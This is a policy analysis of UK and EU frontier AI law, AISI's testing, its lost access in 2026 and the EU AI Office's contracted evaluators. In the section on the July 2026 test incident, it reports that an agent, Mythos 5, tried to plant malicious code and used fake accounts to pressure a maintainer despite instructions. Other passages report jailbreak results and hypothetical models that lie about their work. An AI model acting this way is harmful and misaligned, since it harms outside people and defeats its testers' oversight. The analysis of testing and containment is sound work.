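By September 2024, according to media reports, DSIT planned a bill that would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. The Tony Blair Institute responded to these plans with *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which it wrote jointly with academics, one of whom had been a senior adviser to the technology secretary. The nine other contributors included four people who worked for companies: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Microsoft, Rebecca Stimson of Meta and Max Fenkell of Scale AI. Anderljung of GovAI and Ben Robinson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also contributed. According to an editor's note, contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

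The co-authors accepted a narrow bill on frontier models, but only as part of a wider strategy that would also strengthen existing regulators. They pointed out that the government had given those regulators £10 million to build their AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade.

The bill would initially cover only well-resourced developers of highly capable models. These companies would have to manage their risks and report to the government, but ministers, regulators and expert bodies would later settle most of the technical details, including thresholds, testers' access to models, evaluation methods and the format of reports. The co-authors doubted that compute or training cost alone could identify the right models. They expected regulators to need an updatable combination of measures, and considered it premature to write any threshold into an Act.

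AISI would gain a legal basis and more independence from ministers, but no powers to regulate. The co-authors compared it with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical body that develops measurements and standards. They feared that companies would cooperate less with AISI if it became a regulator. They also warned ministers against treating AISI as they had treated the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that was supposed to become independent but never did.

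The plan is less convincing on penalties. AISI would monitor whether companies complied and publish its findings. Existing regulators would normally enforce the rules, but until their role was clear, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. A company that expects AISI's findings to lead to a fine has almost as much reason to be guarded as if AISI imposed the fine itself. The Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors also described the lack of similar US rules as a reason to regulate uses of AI rather than models for now. That is hard to reconcile with their support for binding duties on developers. Some inconsistency is unsurprising in a paper with so many contributors, but it meant ministers could cite the paper in support of either position.

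The paper advised ministers not to rush, but suggested that early 2025 might be ideal for introducing the bill, after the US election and before the EU finished its Code of Practice.

### Reaching developers in other countries

Most frontier developers are based outside the UK, so the bill needed a way to apply to them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened experts to discuss the problem. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), published that December, presents the conclusions. Jakob Mökander and Robert Trager co-wrote both this report and the Tony Blair Institute's earlier paper.

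The UK could set conditions on sales, as the EU does. Larkspur would then have to meet UK duties before offering its model to customers in London, wherever it had trained the model. A rule about training would achieve much less. For example, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts for using its pictures to train an image generator. Breese reports that Getty dropped this part of its claim after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK.

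Caputo and colleagues suggested a clause that would also apply the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. Suppose Larkspur never sells its model in Britain but publishes the weights in Toronto, and criminals use a copy to shut down a hospital in Leeds. A rule on sales would not cover Larkspur, but this clause could, if the company should have foreseen such attacks. Enforcement would still be difficult, because a British regulator would probably need Canada's help to collect a fine if Larkspur had no staff, property or customers in the UK.

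The convening's conclusions treat this clause as a backstop and warn the government against asserting too much power abroad. In ordinary cases the UK would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators. If an EU body had already tested Larkspur's model, for instance, a British one could accept the results. The Tony Blair Institute's paper also supported mutual recognition, partly because developers worry about leaks if they have to give several governments access to a model. But a network of regulators that trust each other's tests does not yet exist, and Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that no country can create one alone.

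Domestic law can also affect foreign companies indirectly. A developer may apply one country's rules everywhere because running one process is cheaper than running several. Caputo and colleagues hoped for such a "London Effect". Ritchie and colleagues thought a Brussels Effect more likely because the EU's market is larger. The second view is more plausible, since a company that redesigns its testing to satisfy a regulator will usually start with the bigger market. A British law could still influence other governments by example, particularly if it came with methods AISI had already tried.

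Caputo and colleagues preferred incentives for developers that release their weights openly. The government would offer these developers free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage them to take part in the regulatory system. This might appeal to a small company that wants to reassure its customers, but a developer that expects to fail the tests could decline.

### Two years of delay

The government introduced no bill in early 2025. In January, Starmer introduced a plan to expand the use of AI and promised a British approach that would "test AI long before we regulate". Donald Trump took office again later that month, and his administration ordered a review of Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may also have feared losing investment from companies that can easily move abroad. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that some of these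 companies outspent the British state on innovation, and that the government had to approach them with humility and "statecraft".

The bill also became tied to a dispute over copyright. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly for Baroness Kidron's amendment to a separate data bill. The amendment would have required AI models marketed in the UK to comply with British copyright law, including during training. The Commons rejected it each time and the peers eventually gave way, but the government was expected to return to the subject in a "comprehensive" AI bill. According to *Fake bridge, real consequences*, an article by the communications consultancy SEC Newgate, this bill might not appear until mid-2026, and more than 100 MPs and peers had called for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

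This was the opposite of the narrow bill that the Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors had discussed. Duties for a handful of developers now depended on the outcome of a dispute between technology companies and the creative industries. The bill's wider scope gave more people a reason to oppose it, though it might also have attracted more supporters.

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that the government's plans for testing models before release had also lapsed under Starmer.

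### GovAI's proposal for a regulator

While ministers were still considering a bill, Ritchie and colleagues argued in July 2025 that frontier models had become powerful enough to need their own regulator. Developers can change a model's training data or teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but a hospital or bank that buys the model cannot. Many businesses may also come to depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. The UK regulates large banks directly for a similar reason.

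The proposed law would require developers to avoid exposing society to intolerable risks, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on their models. It would not prescribe how to meet these obligations. The chapter gives two examples of a compute threshold for the law's scope, 10^26 FLOP or a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the time. Regulators would adjust the threshold and could add other criteria, such as the number of users or particular dangerous capabilities.

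AISI would stay separate and advise the new regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre provides expertise within government. Ritchie and colleagues thought this separation would be especially useful if the Trump administration saw foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

The chapter calls for "supervisory powers" without explaining them in detail. Peter Wills describes them in a related GovAI paper and a summary of it. Wills writes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that a supervisor can routinely see a company's internal information and has discretion over how to respond. Bank supervisors, for example, read risk assessments, interview staff and examine new products before launch. They can give informal advice, demand changes or take formal action.

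Wills wants the law to forbid AI developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless they accept supervision. Suppose Larkspur has trained such a model but not yet released it, and its engineers are using it to write software. A supervisor learns from a regular report that the model now writes most of the company's code, and asks to interview the security team. The team admits that half of this code is unchecked. The supervisor could first recommend checks in a letter, then require them, and finally delay the model's release until Larkspur has introduced them.

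This would close a gap in the EU's Code, under which Larkspur might use the model internally for months before the AI Office received a report on it. A supervisor could also learn about risks that legislators hadn't foreseen, which is useful when the technology changes every few months.

Wills lists several risks of giving supervisors discretion. Officials may treat companies inconsistently or block useful products, and companies may find it hard to know what officials will accept. A supervisor who could earn far more at a developer may become too deferential, and the confidential information that supervisors hold would attract hackers. In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore recommends supervision only where it can achieve an aim that no other form of regulation can, and where that aim matters more than the risks of discretion. Wills believes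 frontier AI meets these conditions.

Bank supervision partly supports this model, but also shows how it can fail. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes supervisors' powers as ranging from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence, with the milder powers used far more often than the strongest. It also notes that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed in 2023. A British AI supervisor would face even more pressure to hold back if ministers feared that a developer might leave the country.

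The table compares the three proposals.

| Question | Tony Blair Institute | Caputo and colleagues | Ritchie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would the law cover? | Well-resourced developers of highly capable models | Frontier developers, including foreign ones whose systems could foreseeably cause substantial harm in the UK | Developers of models above an adjustable threshold, probably based on compute |
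| Who would enforce it? | Existing regulators, or ministers in the meantime, and perhaps a new regulator later | Left open, but with reliance on foreign regulators where possible | A new, independent regulator |
| What would AISI do? | Develop tests and report on compliance, with independence from ministers | Continue its research as an arm's-length body | Advise the regulator from a separate position within government |

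### What to put in the Act and what to leave out

All these advisers wanted a flexible law. A law can be flexible because Parliament lets someone else set the details, or because it sets broad principles instead of precise rules. It can do one without the other. For example, a minister could use delegated powers to set an exact threshold, or Parliament could write a vague duty of safety into the Act itself.

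Ritchie and colleagues relied on an earlier GovAI paper, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), in choosing between principles and rules. The Tony Blair Institute's paper also cites it. Precise rules are easier to enforce, but Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely oversee how companies applied the principles, and might have permanent staff in developers' offices. The rules would probably become more specific over time.

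The paper's abstract sets out the assumptions behind this advice, including that many safety practices are still at an early stage. That was truer in 2024 than it is now, because the EU's Code has since turned many of these practices into written commitments with deadlines. A British bill could borrow some of these commitments and start with more precise duties than Schuett and colleagues envisaged. Even in 2024, they thought a law could specify what kinds of information developers must report.

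The other choice is how much Parliament should delegate. In the UK, ministers usually set delegated rules through regulations, which Parliament can approve or reject but can hardly ever amend, so the rules can be changed quickly. If an Act had adopted GovAI's example threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2025, it would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which Jared Kaplan says took less compute to train. Parliament would have needed another Act to correct the threshold, whereas a minister with delegated powers could have done so in weeks or months.

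A compute threshold written into an Act is harder for companies to weaken than one ministers can change by regulation. Suppose a developer's model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25. If ministers can change the threshold, the developer needs to persuade only one department to double it, exempting its model. If the threshold is in the Act, the developer has to win over Parliament, where opponents can argue against the change in public. Delegating such decisions to ministers therefore tends to move advisers' work from committee hearings to ministries. That suits think tanks with good contacts in government, such as GovAI, but makes their influence harder for outsiders to trace.

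Ministers may also never use their powers. If an Act leaves the threshold, the duties and the start date to later regulations, it binds nobody until a minister makes those regulations. A minister worried about American investment could put this off for years, and the government could still say it had kept its manifesto promise.

The EU took a middle course. Its legislators wrote the main duties, a start date and an initial threshold of 10^25 FLOP into the AI Act, left much of the detail to the Code and let the Commission change the threshold. The Commission has not changed it, which shows that a power to update a rule may go unused. But because legislators accepted an imperfect threshold, developers in the EU have had binding duties since August 2025.

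A UK bill could follow this pattern by putting the core duties, a provisional threshold and a start date in the Act. As a safeguard, it could also require the regulator to review the threshold every year and publish its reasons if it decided to keep it. Companies would know what they had to do and when, ministers could correct mistakes, and an outdated threshold could not stay in force just because nobody had reviewed it.

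### Arguments against legislating, and the replies

The government's main objection is that frontier development is concentrated in the US and China, which limits what a British law can achieve. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, made this argument to the BBC in December 2026 (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)), but he was more worried that Britain might lose access to the best models. The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper had made the related point that measures which only slow a model's release in the UK do little to make the model safer.

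Oliver Ritchie, lead author of GovAI's chapter, replied to several of these objections in a 2026 essay, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. He proposes requiring developers to follow the commitments most of them made in Seoul, including testing before release. He argues that dependence on foreign models makes minimum standards more important, because the government wants hospitals, courts and benefit offices to use those models.

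The essay also shows that Britain can lose access without passing any law. Ritchie recounts that the US government blocked non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and that the UK had no say. This weakens the idea that Britain can secure access by not legislating. But it also confirms that American decisions can cut Britain off, so Reynolds's worry about provoking one is reasonable.

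Ritchie and colleagues warned in 2025 that companies might abandon the British market over requirements they did not already meet. A law based on the Seoul commitments and the EU's duties would add little for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have already signed the EU's Code. Companies would be more likely to leave if Britain insisted on its own tests or on access that no other government has.

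Ministers also hope that AI will bring economic growth and cheaper public services. They have promised not to raise taxes on working people and have little room to borrow. The Tony Blair Institute has predicted that AI could save the government up to £40 billion a year. Ritchie and colleagues reply that most of the economic benefit will probably go to AI's users, because competition limits what developers can charge. Rules for a few developers would not necessarily slow adoption, and could encourage it if they make users more confident. This argument fails if the rules delay a model's release in Britain, because British companies would then have to wait for tools that their competitors already had.

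Relations with the US affect AISI too. Constantin notes that officials fear a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. Ritchie takes this concern seriously and recommends keeping the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what AISI can tell the regulator. But those limits might prevent the regulator from hearing about a danger that AISI had found. The law would need an exception for severe risks, and companies would probably bargain hard over its wording.

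Ritchie is more worried about relying on goodwill. As models become more dangerous, a company may have less reason to share them with AISI, partly because a warning from the institute could help someone sue the company for negligence. The voluntary system could therefore fail when the government most needs it.

Another objection is that Britain would suffer from a disaster that began abroad whether or not it had banned the model responsible. If criminals used an American model to start a pandemic, the virus would reach the UK anyway, and access to the same model might help British scientists find a cure. Ritchie answers that some threats favour the attacker. An attacker can keep making viruses until one spreads, and if the vaccine is late, many people will already have been harmed. A British regulator could still keep other harms out of the UK, for example by blocking a chatbot that starts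 sexual conversations with children, even if the US allowed it.

These replies show that a British law could achieve something, though less than an American one. Ritchie's political case is weaker. The essay cites polls in which 78% to 89% of the public supported regulating AI, stronger laws or an independent regulator. But people who support "stronger laws" in a survey may not have considered that they could lose access to a model they use every day. Ritchie is also a committed Labour supporter who wants the party to win back voters, so the essay is partly campaigning, though its proposals draw on GovAI's technical work.

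### The Burnham government

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, the department that was preparing the bill. Think tanks had sent DSIT memos, and GovAI had seconded staff to it. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described how Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government. Members of the House of Lords pressed ministers on funding and strategy (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). In September ministers admitted that parts of DSIT had still not been assigned to another department (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026).

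On 8 September the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* relies on a list of capabilities, including the ability to break into computer systems or acquire money independently, rather than a compute threshold. The government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The day before, speakers at an event in Parliament had called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for AISI (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

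Later that month Narayan, the AI minister, said there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the copyright claim overstated the law. Training on unlicensed work can lead to a lawsuit from its owner, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and a developer can still train on licensed or self-produced material. Even if Narayan were right, these barriers would apply only to training in Britain, and not to a model that Larkspur trained in Toronto and sold in London.

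Narayan has put more emphasis on preparing for attacks, and urged countries to "harden and build defences" in an interview (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). Stronger defences would help against misuse of any model, including one whose developer ignores British law. But they would not give the government information about what a developer is building or the power to delay a dangerous release. Ministers have since announced plans for incident reporting, and a Commons committee has recommended legal powers of access to models.

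Burnham hopes to reach an international agreement when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency for this but warns that Britain needs the support of the US and China. Ritchie argues that a domestic law would strengthen Britain's position in such talks by giving it more to bargain with and better evidence of what works. By 1 December Burnham had set out four principles for AI, including independent verification, but had not committed to new laws (Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). Five days later Reynolds said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

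## Who tests the models: the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's contracted evaluators

The UK has no law that requires developers to test frontier models, so the government's AI Security Institute tests some of them with the developers' consent. The EU requires developers to do the testing. The AI Office checks their work and has hired contractors to help. Think tanks have advised on both arrangements, and in the EU some of them also do part of the work.

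### What AISI does and what it has found

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. The government set aside £400 million for it until the end of the decade, an average of roughly £60 million to £70 million a year. Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best ones available. It also argued that a state body can draw on national security information that private evaluators lack. For example, if the police know which step stopped a group from making a toxin, a government tester can check whether a model helps with that step, while an outside firm may not know that the step matters.

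By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. In the report itself, AISI found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers got around the safeguards of every model they examined, though this was becoming harder. Experts needed ten minutes to find a method that worked for many harmful requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

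Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes an earlier exercise in which testers made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 anonymised models. They recorded more than 62,000 harmful results, or about one for every 29 attempts. At that rate, the safeguards will stop a casual user but not an attacker who keeps trying.

More recently, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission because anyone can download them. But if it finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, ministers may have only about half a year to prepare before a model with a similar ability is freely available.

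AISI's conclusions reach ministers quickly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times reported that AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

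Developers receive AISI's results too and can use them to strengthen their safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But AISI cannot order a developer to fix a fault or postpone a launch.

### How AISI lost access in September 2026

The Centre for European Reform's *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*, written soon after Labour took office, noted that several developers of large models had not complied with the previous government's attempt at voluntary self-regulation.

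A more serious failure came in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had given the model only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

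On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

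The White House had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited an article in the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from the Politico report. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models because the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

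AISI could still study the models launched on 22 September as an ordinary customer, but it lost the chance to find problems before release and may also have lost access to versions without safeguards. The US government had interrupted the arrangement, and Britain had no legal means to object. AISI had done nothing to damage its relations with the two companies.

### Whether AISI should have legal powers

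Several advisers want the law to guarantee testers access to models. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued for this since 2024, and MPs on a Commons committee took it up in November 2026. Their argument about incentives is strong. A developer that expects a bad result can currently refuse a test, offer a weaker version of its model or hand over the model two days before launch, and face nothing worse than some bad publicity. Larkspur, the invented Toronto developer, would have more reason to agree to a test if refusing meant it could not sell its model in London.

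Others fear that compulsion would make the companies less open. The Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors gave this reason for keeping AISI separate from any regulator. Suppose Larkspur's engineers notice two months before launch that an unfinished version of their model sometimes lies about its work. If they trust AISI, they might share that version and ask for help. If AISI can use what it learns against Larkspur, the company's lawyers will probably tell the engineers to send only the finished model, on the last day the law allows.

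This is a real drawback, but it depends on who holds the power. Parliament could give it to a regulator and leave AISI to test by agreement, as Oliver Ritchie of GovAI recommends. The regulator would step in only when a developer refused. British financial regulators already have a similar power. They can require a bank to commission and pay for a report from an independent expert, and they don't need to do so often for banks to take informal requests seriously.

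The events of September also show that a British law could do little against an American order, because a company that must choose between obeying the US government and the British one will obey the US government. If the UK had made sales conditional on a test by AISI, British customers would have waited at least 17 days for the new models, plus the time AISI needed to test them. Many people would accept such a delay for a model that might help with serious attacks. But a rule about sales would not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic was not offering it in Britain.

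Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could give AISI a right to test models, but they would also make it less dependent on early access. AISI could set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure and help British firms become trusted evaluators. Other countries' institutes already use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which gives AISI influence that no developer can take away. This work would be useful, but it cannot replace early access to the most capable models.

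### When a test causes harm: July 2026

AISI's own testing went wrong that summer. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. Testers had given AI agents a hacking challenge and internet access, and had switched off some safety filters, to see what an attacker might achieve. They ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

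In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later concluded that the agents had caused no real-world harm.

AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was real and unconnected with the test. Testers therefore can't rely on instructions to keep a model within bounds, and AISI concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

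The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments before resuming most of its testing around the end of September. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

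AISI handled the aftermath well. It published its first account within a week, which a private company might not have done. But it also set its own conditions for resuming and decided for itself that it had met them. No British law sets rules for containing dangerous tests. The problem is wider than AISI, since OpenAI's models were also being evaluated when they broke into Hugging Face.

A frontier AI law could set the same minimum requirements for every tester, whether a developer, a contractor or a public institute. It could require testers to keep agents off the open internet unless they can justify an exception, to have someone on duty who can stop a test, and to have a plan for warning outsiders who might be affected. For the riskiest tests, a second body could approve the arrangements in advance. If legislators increase testing without such rules, there will be more chances for a test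 to go wrong.

### What the EU's Code requires of evaluations

The Centre for European Reform, a think tank with offices in London and Brussels, preferred the EU's division of labour to direct testing by AISI. It argued that developers understand their own models better than a public regulator does, that governments would need fewer specialists, and that companies would have to hand over less information. A weakness of this argument is that developers also want to release their models. The EU's Code of Practice tries to address this conflict of interest through rules on how signatories test.

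First, Larkspur's tests have to measure what they are meant to measure, have some bearing on real use, and give similar results when repeated. If a model answers 90% of a set of virology questions correctly because the answers were in its training data, the score is worthless as a measure of ability. Larkspur also has to test whether its safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them.

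The testers need suitable qualifications, such as a doctorate in a relevant subject or three years of work in the field. They must have enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them. The Code allows 20 business days for most risks, and that time has to cover designing, running and analysing the tests.

Testers must also have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Larkspur should also tell them about the model's design, its training data and the results of earlier tests. These rules apply to outside testers and to the company's own staff, who can also receive a model too late or too few chips to test it properly.

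For each systemic risk, Larkspur must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. They need expertise in the risk and in testing models, as well as good information security, and must agree to protect the company's secrets. Larkspur may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise it could train the model on those questions and get a better result next time.

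Unless its model qualifies for the "similarly safe" exception, Larkspur can go ahead without external evaluators only if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

An exception for failed searches is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the market grow. A developer could also write a call that few firms can answer, with a short contract and strict confidentiality terms. The AI Office could discourage this by publishing a list of evaluators it considers qualified. If five firms on the list had time, Larkspur would struggle to argue that it could not find one.

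External testing continues after release. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. This helps researchers who could not afford thousands of test runs at market prices.

Even so, Larkspur chooses its external evaluators and usually pays them. An evaluator that depends on a few large developers for its income has a reason to soften its criticism. The AI Office therefore needs a way to check the results without going through the developer.

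### The AI Office's €9 million tender

The Commission has the legal power to evaluate models itself, but it needs people who can design the tests. In 2025 it invited bids for "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety", a set of contracts worth €9.08 million in total. Organisations could bid separately for each of the six lots.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
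| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Wider social risks, such as bias and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing how models act as agents | €1.08 million |

The first four lots match the four risks that every signatory of the Code must examine. The fifth covers discrimination, which the drafters removed from that list. The AI Office will therefore have its own tests for a risk that a developer may decide not to examine in detail.

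Lot 1 went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022. Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI. The three subcontractors are GovAI (threat modelling), Nemesys Insights (weapons expertise) and Equistamp (test engineering). *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) adds that FAR.AI will carry out adversarial tests as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

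The weapons contract runs for three years. The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how an attack might happen and at which points a model could help. It will turn these scenarios into tests, try to defeat models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new developments. GovAI's part resembles Luca Righetti's earlier work estimating how much AI might raise the chance of an epidemic.

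SecureBio (2026) will adapt its existing tests, including one on practical virology, and write new ones where there are gaps. It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts so that officials can interpret them. SecureBio already had a contract with the US government's testing centre. Sharing a test lets the US and the EU compare results, but developers have had time to become familiar with it, so the AI Office will need some questions that no developer has seen.

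The consortium will also propose risk thresholds, which the Code largely leaves developers to set. If the AI Office uses them as a benchmark, even informally, a developer with much looser limits will have to explain why.

### Rule-writers as contractors

Some of those who helped shape the rules are now paid to help apply them. SaferAI and Markus Anderljung of GovAI worked on the Code, and GovAI also advises developers on the safety frameworks that the AI Office reviews.

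Advisers may recommend rules that create work for themselves. HackerOne had such an interest when it asked for more attack simulations in the Code. Lot 1 gives GovAI little financial reason to distort its advice. It is worth €600,000 a year among six organisations, and the average share of €100,000 is about 1% of GovAI's spending in 2025.

A think tank gains more from the influence and information that a contract brings than from the fee. A contractor meets officials regularly, hears what worries them and helps to define the scenarios by which they judge a model. If GovAI advised Larkspur on how to define its tiers for biological risk, and then helped the AI Office decide which biological scenarios matter most, Larkspur might get a framework that fits the regulator's expectations unusually well. GovAI's staff might also find it awkward to tell the AI Office that a framework they had worked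 on was too weak.

People who helped write a rule are good at applying it because they know what it was meant to achieve, but they are also less likely to notice when it is mistaken. For example, if biological risk depends more on who can obtain the materials than on what information a model can provide, a consortium of specialists in testing models may be slow to point this out.

The AI Office has few alternatives, because not many organisations can test whether a model helps with a biological attack, and staff at most of them already know each other. Large consulting firms have fewer ties to the Code's drafters, but many have little experience of AI safety and have AI developers as clients. The Commission at least chose its contractors through an open tender, so the public can see more of this arrangement than of a private memo or a secondment.

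It could go further and publish each contractor's other clients. It could also bar anyone who has advised a developer on a framework from work related to that framework, and ask an unconnected group, perhaps from public health, to review the threat models. These steps would cost little, though barring past advisers might exclude some of the best-qualified people.

### Comparing the two bodies

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. If all six contracts last three years, they will add about €3 million a year in outside help, a small fraction of AISI's annual budget.

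| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Main tester | AISI, for models it selects | The developer, for every model with systemic risk |
| Access for officials | By agreement | By law since August 2026 |
| Specialist staff | More than 100 | 36, plus contractors |
| If the results are bad | AISI advises the developer and ministers | The Commission can order changes or restrict sales |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI Office, because AISI also does research and the EU's developers do most of the testing. But the AI Office's 36 people still have to read the developers' reports, supervise the contractors and decide when to test a model themselves. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission in May 2026 about the mismatch between the AI Office's resources and its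 tasks.

Before August, the AI Office depended on developers' goodwill, much as AISI does. The Next Web reported that the Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission promised a blueprint for structured access, meaning agreed ways for testers to use a model without exposing it to theft.

The best arrangement would combine AISI's staff with the AI Office's powers. The UK could get closer to this by passing a law that gives AISI similar powers, and the EU could do so by hiring more staff for the AI Office. The two bodies could also share the work. AISI has tested many more models than the AI Office, which could ask it for advice on methods, although developers would probably object if AISI passed on confidential results.

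### How much a tester can see

A right of access is of little use unless it specifies what the tester can see. The table shows four broad levels of access, each usually adding to the one above it.

| Level | What the tester receives | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The product that customers get | Can a user get dangerous help from it? |
| Extended use | An early version or one with fewer safeguards, and its written reasoning | What could an attacker do after getting past the safeguards? |
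| The model's internals | Its weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Is it hiding an ability, and how easily can someone remove its safeguards? |
| Records and staff | Training data, test results, security logs and interviews | Has the company followed its own safety framework? |

Suppose Larkspur's model refuses every question about pathogens. A tester with ordinary access can report only that the safeguards held. A tester given a version that does not refuse finds that the model can explain most of the steps. One who can retrain the model finds that the refusals can be removed in an afternoon. One who can also read internal records learns that Larkspur's engineers knew this in March but left it out of the model report. Each tester did competent work, but only the last could have told the AI Office all of this.

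Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators who can only query a model cannot audit it properly. Access to the model's internals allows evaluators to run stronger attacks and search more thoroughly for hidden problems, and documentation helps them decide where to look.

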